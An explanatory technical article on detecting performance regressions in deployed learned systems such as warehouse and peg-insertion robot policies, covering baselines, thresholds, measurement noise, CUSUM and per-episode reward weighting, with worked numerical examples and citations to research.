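# Performance-dip detectors for deployed learned systems: detection rates, false alarms and seed sensitivity

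## What a performance-dip detector does

A performance-dip detector is a program that tracks the score of a deployed machine-learning system and raises an alarm when the score drops suddenly. Some detectors also restore an earlier version of the system. They exist because people keep retraining learned systems after release, and retraining does not always help.

The operators of a warehouse robot arm might retrain its box-packing skill every weekend on the past week's experience and install the result every Monday. The arm might pack a little better each week for five weeks, then in the sixth still fill the boxes but more slowly and less neatly, with nothing in the new software to explain why. An engineer could compare two versions of ordinary software line by line, but a retrained skill is a large file of numbers. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed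 Planner*, point out that such a skill comes without a changelog, that engineers can check its behaviour only statistically, and that a fault may first show up in the field.

The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, from an empty box to a full or abandoned one. The *reward* consists of the points that a formula written by the engineers awards for progress during each episode. Each Monday's policy is a new *version*. A *regression* is a change after which the robot performs worse than before (unrelated to the statistical method of the same name).

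Before Monday, a *promotion gate* tests the new version and blocks it if it falls short. After Monday, the dip detector runs on the deployed version, and its alarm triggers a *rollback* to last week's version.

### The monitoring loop

For as long as the system stays in service, the monitor repeats four steps: measure a score, compare it with a baseline, decide, act.

Suppose the operators average the reward over thirty episodes each week. That average is an estimate. Another thirty episodes with the same policy would give a somewhat different number, because items arrive in different positions and sensors are noisy. Much of the difficulty in detecting dips comes from this variation.

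The baseline is the score that operators have come to expect. If the last three weeks gave 198, 204 and 200 points, their median, 200, is a reasonable baseline. If this week gives 160, the dip is (200 − 160) / 200, or 20%. Some monitors compare errors instead of points, so an increase means worse performance. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for instance, the baseline is the model's expected loss (its average penalty for mistakes) under conditions where it is known to perform satisfactorily.

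The simplest decision rule is a threshold on the latest measurement. With a threshold of 15%, a dip of 20% raises the alarm. Other rules, such as CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), add up small shortfalls over many measurements. Either way, somebody has to choose how much loss to put up with. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write that choice into the problem itself. In their formulation no alarm should sound as long as

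R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol

where R_S is the model's expected loss on data like those it learned from, R_T is its expected loss on the data it meets in service, and ε_tol is the increase that the operators tolerate. A model that has become worse by less than ε_tol counts as healthy.

What to do after an alarm is a separate problem. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, complain that most research has taken one answer for granted, namely to retrain. Their own scheme, for prediction models that work on a stream of data, has four actions:

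- Continue with the current model.
- Retrain, provided that a detector has fired, enough correct answers have arrived to learn from, and the current model has measurably degraded.
- Alert a person, if there are signs of change but one of those conditions fails.
- Roll back, for instance when a freshly retrained model does worse during a trial period.

One reason to be cautious about retraining is that the data feed may be broken. A detector that tracks the error rate may be unable to distinguish corrupted inputs from a real change in the world, and a model retrained on those inputs learns the corruption. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) consider driverless cars and medical devices, and add the more drastic responses of handing control back to a human or halting the machine. They note that starting a new round of training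 is not an option with a passenger in the car.

Rollback is often the safe choice, but it takes preparation, and someone must have kept the old version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that engineers test in advance, since the old version may also need its old settings, its old tools and a compatible copy of the system's memory. Rollback cannot undo some consequences, such as a customer's parcel that a packing robot crushed before engineers restored its earlier policy.

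Rollback also assumes that the new version caused the dip. Greenberg and Mannor study the opposite situation, in which the policy stays fixed after training and the surroundings change. A worn gripper or a heavier kind of box would lower the packing robot's score just as a bad version would, and the score alone does not separate the two causes. If the gripper is at fault, last week's policy will struggle with it too. Qin and colleagues similarly point out that rolling back a learned skill restores numbers whose usefulness depends on an environment that may have changed since training.

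### Three other monitors

Engineers attach several kinds of monitor to learned systems. Each kind measures something different, so any one of them can raise an alarm when nothing the others measure warrants one.

An *input-drift detector* compares incoming data with earlier data, without needing to know whether the system's answers are right. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Ontario took before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change, with some delay, while the usual measure of the model's accuracy across 14 conditions stayed about the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas call such a shift benign. For example, a model that separates two classes cleanly will still do so if the share of one class falls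 from 70% to 30%. In the warehouse, a new brand of cardboard could change the camera images and cause the drift detector to fire. If the arm still packs as well as before, the dip detector does not fire, no single attempt goes wrong, and there is no candidate for the promotion gate to check.

Kore and colleagues argue that drift alarms are still useful where correct diagnoses arrive weeks late or cost too much to collect all the time. The hospital can then use an alarm to decide when a proper re-test is worth paying for.

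*Per-episode failure detectors* work on a much shorter timescale. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) defines the task as classifying an attempt as fine or failing, as early as possible, from what the robot has observed and done so far in that attempt. Agia looks for two symptoms. The first is erratic motion. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of moves, carry out the first few, then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time, and a large disagreement in the overlap is a warning sign. The second is a robot that stalls or drifts off even though its successive plans agree. To detect this, Agia uses a vision-language model (a model that can answer questions about images and video) to judge the robot's progress.

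Suppose the packing arm gets stuck on one box. The per-episode detector should fire within that attempt. Even if the attempt earns no reward, one bad episode in thirty lowers the weekly average by only about 3%, well below a 15% threshold. The boxes look the same as usual, and no new version is waiting to be deployed.

A *promotion gate* is a test that a new version must pass before it enters service. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a strict gate for robot policies. It computes a margin of uncertainty for the difference between the candidate's success rate and the current version's, and promotes the candidate outright only if the gain is at least 1.5 times that margin. Smaller gains go to a second, paired comparison. If each version runs 100 test episodes and the current version succeeds in 50, the candidate needs 70 successes to be promoted outright; 65 would send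 it to the second comparison. Such a gate guards against *false promotion*, which is admitting a version that is not really better. The gate built by Qin and colleagues is less strict. It admits a candidate if its average reward stays within 10% of the current version's, so a slightly worse version can pass even when the gate works as designed.

If the weekend's training goes badly and the candidate policy drops many items on the test bench, the gate blocks it. Last week's policy stays in place, so the three monitors on the warehouse floor have no dip to detect.

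People build dip detectors for the remaining case, in which a candidate does well on the test bench but, once in service, handles every item a little more slowly and places it a little less neatly. No attempt is erratic or stalls, the boxes and lighting are the usual ones, and the gate has already passed the candidate. The regression shows only in the average reward, which falls from 200 to 160. A version can also be sound when it passes the gate and fail later, as sensors become noisier or motors respond more slowly. For this reason, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) says checks must continue after activation.

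The separation is less clear in practice than in these examples. A robot's own movements determine what its camera records next, so a worse policy can produce unfamiliar images, and a drift detector that reads whole episodes might also fire. A *canary release* falls between the gate and the dip detector, because the new version first handles a small part of the real work while the old one does the rest. Sadeghian and colleagues require every retrained model to pass a canary release. Even so, the dip detector can only react to a version already in service, whereas the gate acts before a version can do damage in full service.

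### Names for the same task

Qin and colleagues use the term "dip detector", while Greenberg and Mannor use *degradation test*. Statisticians would call the task *change detection*, or change-point detection, which means finding when a stream of measurements starts to behave differently. Software engineers, who look for updates that break things, call it *regression detection*.

The term "regression" is also used for language models, where it can refer to a single question. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a regression as a question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong, and proposes sending the riskiest questions back to the old model. Whole systems can regress too. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that keeps fine-tuning small language models. On one benchmark, it added 17 training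 examples to repair two remaining errors, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it rolled the change back.

"Drift detector" is the name most likely to mislead. Sadeghian and colleagues use it for several methods that track a model's error rate. By the distinction above, those methods are performance monitors, which are closely related to dip detectors, not input-drift detectors.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

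At any check, performance has either fallen or not, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance has fallen** | Detection | Missed regression |
| **Performance has not fallen** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The *detection rate* is the share of regressions that fall in the "detection" cell. If the packing robot's performance drops four times in a year and an alarm follows three of those drops, the rate is 75%. The rate means little on its own, because a detector that sounded an alarm every week would score 100%.

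A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when performance has not fallen, and its rate must be stated per unit of time. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each weekly check has about a 41% chance of at least one over a year, if the checks are independent. Greenberg and Mannor therefore limit the probability of a false alarm within a fixed number of episodes. Podkopaev and Ramdas limit the probability that one *ever* occurs, however long the monitoring lasts. Another common measure is the *average run length*, the expected number of checks before an alarm. It should be long for a healthy system (100 weeks in the example above) and short for a degraded one.

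*Detection delay* is the time between the regression and the alarm. The acceptable delay depends on the damage done in the meantime. Greenberg and Mannor think a detector should often catch a change within tens of episodes, and a critical failure in less than one episode. If operators compute a robot's score only once a week, no decision rule can detect changes that quickly.

The table does not specify where the line between its two rows falls. If the operators tolerate a 15% loss and the robot becomes 8% worse, the detector is right to stay silent by their standard, but it has missed a regression by the plain definition. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the regressions included in it.

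### Injected regressions, runs and seeds

Filling in the table requires knowing when performance really fell, and in ordinary service nobody knows that with certainty. Researchers therefore damage the system themselves at a known time, for example by adding random noise to the numbers that make up the policy, and check whether an alarm follows. This deliberate damage is called an *injected regression*. Periods without an injection are harder to interpret because ordinary training can also make a policy worse, so an alarm in such a period may be false or correct.

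Training involves chance, so researchers usually repeat the whole experiment several times. Each complete execution of training and deployment is a *run*, usually labelled by its *seed*, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of "random" numbers, so in principle others can use it to repeat the run exactly.

A seed fixes only the random choices that the programmers connected to it. Qin and colleagues found that their own released code did not pass the seed to the simulated training environments. The seed fixed the neural networks' starting values and the learning algorithm's sampling, but not the sensor noise, simulated motor failures or object placement, so two training runs with the same seed could still have differed.

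## Measuring a dip: the score, the baseline and the threshold

Qin and colleagues tested a very simple dip detector in a simulation where two robot arms learn to push a peg into a hole. Each *iteration* is a round of training, after which the deployed policy attempts the task thirty times. If the mean reward over those attempts falls more than 15% below the median of the last three iterations, the system restores the previous version.

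Write S(t) for the mean reward at iteration t, B(t) for the baseline and d(t) for the dip. The rule is then:

B(t) = median of S(t−1), S(t−2) and S(t−3)

d(t) = (B(t) − S(t)) / B(t)

Roll back if d(t) > 0.15, which is the same as S(t) < 0.85 × B(t).

Here is the rule at work on the warehouse packing arm, whose first three weekly scores were 198, 204 and 200.

| Week | Score | Previous three scores | Baseline | Dip | Action |
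|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 206 | 198, 204, 200 | 200 | −3.0% | None |
| 5 | 176 | 204, 200, 206 | 204 | 13.7% | None |
| 6 | 168 | 200, 206, 176 | 200 | 16.0% | Roll back |

The score fell by 30 points in week 5, but the rule didn't raise an alarm until week 6, after a further fall of only 8 points. By then, "the previous version" was week 5's, which was already bad. A rule that restores the best earlier version would avoid this problem. *Ctrl-Z*, a 2019 method for rescuing unstable reinforcement learning, reverts in this way.

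### Which score to monitor

Qin and colleagues score the peg task by dense reward, which gives points throughout an episode, rather than by the share of attempts that end with the peg in the hole.

The simulator checks for success only at the last of 500 steps. In one twenty-iteration run of the study's main configuration, the arms reached a successful position and then lost it in 45.0% of episodes, and held it to the end in 1.5%. For each of the four seeds, the best result at any check over the first eight iterations was one success in thirty.

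A success rate of zero cannot fall, so if a policy succeeds in 0 of 30 attempts before someone damages it, the score cannot show the damage (and the formula above divides by zero). A baseline of 1 success in 30 is hardly better. If the policy's true success rate is 1 in 30 and does not change, the chance of no successes in the next 30 attempts is (29/30)^30, or about 36%, and the rule would treat that result as a dip of 100%.

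Measured success becomes less noisy as the success rate rises above 50%, but only slowly. The *standard error* of a measurement is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. For a success rate p over n episodes, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50% and n = 30, the standard error is 9 percentage points, or 18% of the baseline, which is larger than the dip the rule is meant to detect. At p = 95% it is only 4 points, and binary success becomes a usable score. When Qin and colleagues spent the whole training budget on one policy instead of four that take turns, that policy's peak success was between 86.7% and 100%, depending on the seed. Success would be a reasonable score to monitor for a policy that good, and it is closer to what the operators want.

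Dense reward has a weakness too, because a policy can earn a lot of it without finishing the task. The single policies that nearly always succeeded had peak rewards of 454 to 471, while the rotating policies that almost never succeeded still reached 318 to 338. Reward therefore drops by about 30% between near-certain success and near-certain failure, and a 15% threshold is about halfway between them. If reward and success fall roughly together between those two points, which nobody has checked, a robot could lose much of its ability to finish the task before the detector raised an alarm.

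A detector can use both kinds of score. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a loop in which successive sessions edit a robot's policy, with a revert rule that checks the success rate first. The rule uses finer measures, such as how close the robot came to the goal, only if success has not clearly changed, and these can never override the direction of the success rate. The success rate triggered 42% of the reverts. The closest approach to the goal, which the success rate does not capture, triggered another 35%. Most of the rest came from batches in which every episode aborted.

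### Choosing the baseline

One odd measurement barely moves a median, but the choice of baseline can decide whether a dip is detected. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the detector missed three injected regressions in its bad run. The last was a dip of 13.4% against the median of the last three scores, which the detector used as its baseline. Against the mean of the preceding three, the dip was 19.2%, which would have exceeded the 15% threshold.

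The current score was 0.866 of the median and 0.808 of the mean. If both figures come from the same three earlier scores, as the description suggests, the mean was about 7% higher than the median, so the highest score was at least 21% above the middle one. For example, scores of 196, 200 and 247 have a median of 200 and a mean of 214.3, and a new score of 173.2 would give the two published dips.

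The correct size of the dip depends on the score of 247. If that score came from a lucky batch of episodes, the median was the right baseline because it discounted it, and the policy had lost about 13%. If it was the latest score and reflected a real improvement, the robot lost 30% of what it could do the week before. Three scores are too few to tell which is true, but running the same version for another thirty episodes would probably be enough.

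The median is sometimes the more sensitive baseline. After scores of 160, 200 and 200, a new score of 165 is 17.5% below the median but only 11.6% below the mean, because the one bad week lowers the mean. The study's summary table reports dips relative to the mean, while the detector uses the median, so the average dip of 17.6% in the rollback experiment cannot be compared directly with the 15% threshold.

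Both of these baselines move. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for detecting changes in incoming data, distinguishes three kinds of reference window, and the same options exist for scores. A *sliding* window keeps its size and moves along with the data, a *fixed* window stays the same until someone resets it, and a *growing* window has a fixed start and adds each new measurement.

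A fixed reference makes an alarm easier to interpret. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on data drift in online retail, describes a test that can use either a moving or a fixed reference, and notes that with a fixed reference any change in the result comes from the current data alone. With a moving baseline, the measured dip can change because the baseline did. For example, a robot that scores 174 in two consecutive weeks may have a dip of 13% in the first week and none in the second if its baseline has fallen.

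But a fixed reference becomes outdated as the system improves. Suppose the packing arm improves from 200 to 260 over a few months and then falls to 180. Its performance has dropped 31% from 260 but only 10% from the original 200, so the detector raises no alarm. Operators can reset the reference after each accepted improvement, but they then have to decide what counts as one.

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* uses the best version so far as its baseline, so the baseline resets automatically. But the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. With ten equally good versions and normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true level, and an unchanged policy then looks as if it has regressed. Measuring the top-scoring version again before using its score corrects this.

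### Two blind spots of the moving median

Suppose the packing arm's score has been steady at 200 and a bad version lowers it by 13% to 174, where it stays.

| Check | Score | Previous three scores | Baseline | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drop | 174 | 200, 200, 200 | 200 | 13% |
| One check later | 174 | 200, 200, 174 | 200 | 13% |
| Two checks later | 174 | 200, 174, 174 | 174 | 0% |

After two further checks, the baseline has fallen to the lower score of 174. The next bad version can lower the score by another 13%, to 151, and a third can lower it to 132. By then the robot has lost 34% of its original performance, although the dip never exceeded 13%. Using a mean as the baseline would not help, because it starts to fall one check after the drop, to 191, and reaches 174 by the third.

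The other blind spot is steady decline. Suppose every iteration keeps a fraction r of the previous score. The last three scores are then in falling order, so their median is the middle one, from two iterations ago, and the current score is r² times that baseline. The rule fires only if r² < 0.85, which means r < 0.922. Any steady decline slower than about 7.8% per iteration goes on forever without an alarm. A policy that loses 7% each time shows a constant dip of 13.5%, and after ten iterations it has lost 52% of its score. (The mean does very slightly better here, with a limit of about 7.7%.)

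That calculation leaves out noise. In practice, a 7% decline per iteration would probably set off the alarm at some point, because a reading that hovers at 13.5% will eventually cross 15% by chance. Slower declines are more dangerous because they are harder to detect. At 3% per iteration, the dip holds steady at 5.9%, which is hard to distinguish from no dip, yet the score falls by 46% over twenty iterations.

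Qin and colleagues trained two other methods on the same task for comparison, and both got slowly worse during training. For one of them, SkiMo, the share of episodes in which the robots achieved nothing rose from an average of 29% early in training to 87% late in training. They did not run the dip detector on those policies, and the regressions they injected to test it were all sudden, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of how well it detects slow decline.

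The usual remedy is to add a comparison with older results. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system at the database company MongoDB that compared each speed test with the previous run, a run from a week earlier, and the last stable release. The older comparisons were meant to catch small losses that add up. *MOSS* (2026), a monitor for search and recommendation systems, compares each run with a 7-day average, and separately compares that average with a 30-day one.

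Both of *MOSS*'s baselines move, so it has a smaller blind spot of the same kind. The average measurement is about 3.5 days old in a 7-day window and about 15 days old in a 30-day window. The abrupt check warns at a drop of 1.5 points, so a steady decline triggers it only if the score falls by more than about 0.43 points a day. The gradual check warns at a gap of 1.0 point, which takes a decline of about 0.09 points a day, so neither check detects a slower one.

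Only a fixed reference can close the gap completely. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends using two tests together for medical systems, one for how far performance has fallen since before deployment and one for whether it is still above a required minimum. A minimum of 170 points for the packing arm would catch the 7% decline in the third week, when the score falls to 161.

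*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of methods that monitor a classifier's performance, reports that large windows may miss rapid changes, while small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones. This is why *MOSS* and the MongoDB system run several comparisons at once.

### How much noise is in a measured dip

Suppose the packing arm averages 200 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 40. The mean of thirty episodes then has a standard error of 40/√30, or 7.3 points, which is 3.7% of the average.

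The baseline is noisy as well. If the noise is normally distributed and the measurements are independent, the median of three has about 0.45 times the variance of a single measurement, and the mean of three has 0.33 times. The variances of independent measurements add, so the gap between the current score and the median baseline has 1.45 times the variance of one score. Its standard deviation is √1.45 × 7.3, or 8.8 points, which makes the measured dip uncertain by about 4.4 percentage points. The mean would give 4.2, so using the median for its resistance to outliers adds only about 0.2 points of uncertainty. A fixed baseline from several hundred episodes would reduce the uncertainty to about 3.7.

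The invented standard deviation of 40 is close to that of the real experiment. In a separate part of Qin and colleagues' study, a promotion gate kept all twelve injected regressions out of service, so there was no particular reason for the deployed policy to dip at those moments. The measured dips still had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. The dips were measured against a mean baseline, so dividing by √1.33 gives 3.7% for a single thirty-episode score, and multiplying that by √30 gives about 20% for a single episode. This estimate is rough because it rests on twelve readings from four runs and includes any real changes due to training.

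With this much noise, a policy that has truly lost 15% will set off the alarm about half the time. The missed dip of 13.4% was 1.6 points short of the threshold, well within the uncertainty, so another thirty episodes with the same damaged policy could easily have triggered a rollback.

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many episodes, or 120 per check instead of 30. Hinder and colleagues point out that no amount of data is enough to detect every change, because there could always be a smaller one.

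Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that a whole batch shares. A camera that is slightly out of alignment all week shifts the scores of all thirty episodes in the same direction. Daly and colleagues model each measurement as a true level plus noise, and report seeing the noise in their own tests correlate with time. In such cases, the formula s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of single-episode scores, understates the error in the average.

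The baseline may also be biased in one direction. Qin and colleagues measured the final undamaged policy from each of the four runs three more times and compared the results with that run's baseline. In every run, the average was higher than the baseline, by between 0.5% and 10.3%. In the run with the 10.3% gap, a regression would have to remove about 23% of the policy's real performance before its score fell to 85% of the baseline.

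The paper does not explain the gap. Some of it may be luck, but lag plausibly contributes. When a policy is improving, the median of the last three scores comes from an older, weaker version than the latest one. If each version scores 5% better than the one before, a new version that scores 19% below its immediate predecessor is just under 15% below the median, so it stays in service.

### Percentages, points and units of noise

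A percentage threshold only makes sense if the score has a meaningful zero. Engineers could add 200 points to every episode's reward without changing the robot. A 20% fall from 200 to 160 would then become a 10% fall from 400 to 360. Negative rewards cause a worse problem because they reverse the sign of the percentage. A fall from −50 to −80 gives a "dip" of −60%, which would count as a large improvement under the rule.

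This is a practical problem with the peg task. In another of Qin and colleagues' tests, a badly configured safety layer replaced 75% of the robots' actions with zeros, yet mean reward fell only 6%, from 318.1 to 299.1. A detector with a 15% threshold would have missed the fault.

An alternative is to set the threshold in points, as *MOSS* does with a warning at 1.5 points and a critical alert at 2.5. Adding a constant to the score then no longer affects detection, and operators can choose a drop that matters in practice. But an absolute threshold does not carry over from one task to another. The revert rule in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* uses margins such as 3 episodes or 20 millimetres. It fired most often on the tasks where the margin was smallest relative to the batch, with reverts after 37% of edits on a syringe-packing task and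 5 to 15% on single-object tasks. The syringe policies may really have regressed more often, but the small margin is a likely explanation.

A threshold set in percentages or points does not account for how noisy the score is. MongoDB's early system used the same threshold for every test, 10% by default. Most tests varied by less than 10% from run to run, but some varied by 20% or more. The noisy tests set off alarms constantly, while real losses on the quiet tests were too small to register. Daly and colleagues compare two tests and conclude that no single threshold could have worked for both. By one way of counting, 99% of the system's alerts were false. Adjusting the threshold for each test helped somewhat, and MongoDB eventually replaced the system.

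The alternative is to divide the change by its standard error, so that the threshold is in units of noise. Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, describe such a rule at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The rule compares 12 measurements taken after a software change with 12 to 24 taken before it by computing Student's t, the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. To flag a change, t must exceed 7. With 12 measurements on each side and the textbook form of the test, the averages must differ by about 2.9 times the standard deviation of a single measurement.

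The noise condition is not enough by itself, because a trivial change can meet it when a test has very little noise. If single measurements vary by 0.1%, a slowdown of 0.3% is enough. Mozilla therefore also requires the change to be larger than 2%, which excludes changes that are real but too small to matter.

The rule still raises false alarms and misses regressions. In a year of Mozilla's data, engineers marked 12.5% of the grouped alerts as invalid, and 6.8% of the groups contained at least one alert that an engineer had to add by hand. The second figure is probably too low, because it excludes any regressions that the engineers also missed.

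*Ctrl-Z* (2019) uses the Mann–Whitney test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. The test takes every pair of one episode from the current policy and one from an earlier policy, and counts how often the current one scored higher. If it scored higher in well below half of the pairs, the policy has probably become worse. One extreme episode has little influence on the result. But a new fault that ruins one episode in thirty also hardly shows up, however severe the damage, and the test doesn't estimate how much reward was lost.

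A robot checked weekly cannot copy Mozilla's rule directly, because twelve measurements after each change would take twelve weeks. But each check produces thirty separate episode scores, which are enough to estimate the noise. The packing arm could roll back only if the dip exceeds 15% and is also at least three times its standard error. For the arm described above, three standard errors come to about 26 points and 15% comes to 30, so the arm rolls back only when the dip exceeds 15%. For a more erratic arm, with a standard deviation of 120 points per episode, three standard errors come to 79 points, so it would have to lose 40% of its score before rolling back. Its operators can run more episodes, tolerate more false alarms, or accept that they will not detect a 15% loss from thirty episodes a week.

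## Detectors that add up evidence over time

Suppose a bad version lowers the packing arm's true score by 7.3 points, from 200 to 192.7. The loss is 3.7%, which equals one standard error of a weekly score, so a healthy arm has a dip at least that large in about one week in six. After sixteen weeks, however, the average of the scores has a standard error of only 1.8 points, and the loss is four times as large. A one-shot threshold makes no use of this, because it compares each score with the baseline and then discards the result. With a fixed baseline of 200, the 15% rule would take about twenty years on average to raise an alarm. (The median-of-three rule has an additional handicap, since its baseline follows the score down.)

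### CUSUM

The best-known remedy is CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. For a score that should not fall, the rule is:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (μ₀ − x_t)/σ − k)

Raise an alarm if C_t > h

Here x_t is the latest score, μ₀ is the baseline and σ is the standard deviation of a healthy system's scores, so the fraction is the shortfall in units of noise. Each step adds the new shortfall to the running sum C and subtracts a fixed *allowance*, k. In a healthy system the shortfalls average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down. If the shortfalls average more than k, the sum climbs until it passes the alarm limit, h. The sum cannot go below zero. Otherwise a long run of good weeks would push it far below zero, and a later regression would take longer to raise it past h.

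*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. For the packing arm, where σ is 7.3 points, the allowance (kσ) is 3.65 points and the alarm limit (hσ) is 36.5 points. In this invented series, a bad version lowers the true score by 10 points from week 4.

| Week | Score | Shortfall from 200 | Shortfall minus allowance | Running sum |
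|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | −3 | −6.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 194 | 6 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 201 | −1 | −4.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 187 | 13 | 9.35 | 9.35 |
| 5 | 193 | 7 | 3.35 | 12.70 |
| 6 | 184 | 16 | 12.35 | 25.05 |
| 7 | 195 | 5 | 1.35 | 26.40 |
| 8 | 189 | 11 | 7.35 | 33.75 |
| 9 | 191 | 9 | 5.35 | 39.10 (alarm) |

The lowest score, 184, is only 8% below the baseline, so the 15% rule would not have fired in any of these weeks. CUSUM fires at the sixth measurement after the change.

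The running sum also gives a rough date for the change. It was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the drop began with week 4's version. If so, rolling back to week 8's version would restore a bad one. The average shortfall from week 4 onward, 10.2 points, estimates the size of the loss.

The date can be wrong, though. In the textbook's example, the mean shifts at the eighth observation and the alarm comes at the twelfth. The sum has been above zero since the second observation, so an operator who trusted the date would have looked too early and blamed the wrong version.

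The choice of k determines which drops CUSUM detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the standard advice, which is to set k to δ/2 for a shift of δ standard deviations. With this setting, CUSUM adds up evidence in a literal sense. Let y be the shortfall in units of σ. If the noise is normal, then

log [p(y after a drop of δ) / p(y with no drop)] = δ(y − δ/2)

The right-hand side is δ times the amount that CUSUM adds at each step, so the sum measures how strongly the recent scores favour a drop over no drop. Bourazas adds that no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects a shift of exactly δ sooner on average, but this claim does not cover shifts of other sizes.

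The textbook chapter compares CUSUM with a rule that raises an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The figures are average run lengths, in measurements.

| Shift in the mean | Single-measurement rule | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 28.7 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
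| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

CUSUM detects a drop of one standard deviation in about a quarter of the time the single-measurement rule takes, and it raises fewer false alarms. With weekly checks of the packing arm, that is ten weeks instead of 44. The single-measurement rule is slightly faster for very large drops, so quality engineers often run both. These charts detect shifts in either direction, but a dip detector needs only the lower side. Using only that side halves the false alarms and barely affects the detection of drops.

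With the head start in the last column, the sum begins at h/2 instead of zero. Engineers use it just after restarting a process, when a fault is more likely. Installing a new policy is a similar situation.

The exponentially weighted moving average is a close alternative to CUSUM that gradually reduces the influence of old scores. Each new average is λ times the latest score plus (1 − λ) times the previous average. With λ = 0.2 and the same false-alarm rate as CUSUM, it also takes 10.4 measurements to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

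All of these run lengths assume that the healthy mean is known. If the packing arm's baseline is 3.65 points too high, a healthy arm appears to have dropped by half a standard deviation, and the table gives a false alarm every 38 weeks. A baseline averaged from four weekly scores typically has an error of that size. A baseline that is too low hides regressions, and Qin and colleagues' baselines were too low in all four runs.

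Machine-learning engineers often use a relative of CUSUM called the *Page–Hinkley test*. It compares each measurement with the average of all measurements so far, so it needs no separate baseline. It raises an alarm when the running sum of these differences has risen far enough above its lowest point so far, which is equivalent to resetting the sum at zero as CUSUM does. After a drop, the average gradually moves toward the new level, so a small regression that isn't detected early may never cause an alarm.

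### Weighting the rewards within an episode

CUSUM on weekly averages reduces each episode to a single number. Greenberg and Mannor wanted to check several times per episode, and they also found that total reward is often a poor summary of an episode.

Running CUSUM on individual rewards is not a good solution, because its run-length tables apply to independent measurements from one distribution, and rewards within an episode meet neither condition. The packing arm's first reach is much the same every time, so early rewards vary little. Later rewards depend on how the items landed, and one fumble can delay everything after it. Greenberg and Mannor measured rewards in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner, over 10,000 episodes with a fixed policy. The variance changed throughout the 1,000 time steps of an episode, and rewards remained correlated for hundreds of steps.

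Whole episodes are easier to handle. As long as the policy and its surroundings stay the same, each episode is an independent draw from the same distribution. Greenberg and Mannor therefore record a *reference set* of episodes from a period when the system worked properly. From these they estimate the mean reward at each of the T time steps and the covariance matrix Σ₀, a T-by-T table of how much each reward varies and how it varies together with the others. The weights are

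W = 1ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹

where 1 is a vector of T ones. Each step's weight is thus the sum of one column of the inverse matrix. The test multiplies each reward by its weight, adds up the results over recent episodes, and raises an alarm if the total is too low. When the rewards are independent, each weight is simply 1 divided by the variance, so noisy steps count for less.

Take an episode with two independent rewards, one with variance 1 and one with variance 9, and a fault that lowers both by ε.

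| What the test adds up | Average fall per episode | Variance | Fall² / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards, equally weighted | 2ε | 10 | 0.40ε² |
| The quiet reward alone | ε | 1 | 1.00ε² |
| Both rewards, weighted 1 and 1/9 | 1.11ε | 1.11 | 1.11ε² |

The last column shows the evidence from one episode, and evidence grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The plain average therefore needs about 2.8 times as many episodes as the weighted test (1.11/0.40). If ε is 0.5 and the operators want a 90% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a single test needs 86 episodes with the plain average and 31 with the weighted test.

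Equal weighting does worse here than ignoring the noisy reward. The same thing happened in HalfCheetah, where later rewards are noisier. In some scenarios, three standard tests (the plain mean, CUSUM, and Hotelling's test for a change in several averages at once) did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten complete episodes.

For any covariance matrix, the corresponding gain for large numbers of episodes is

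G² = (1ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ₀ 1) / T²

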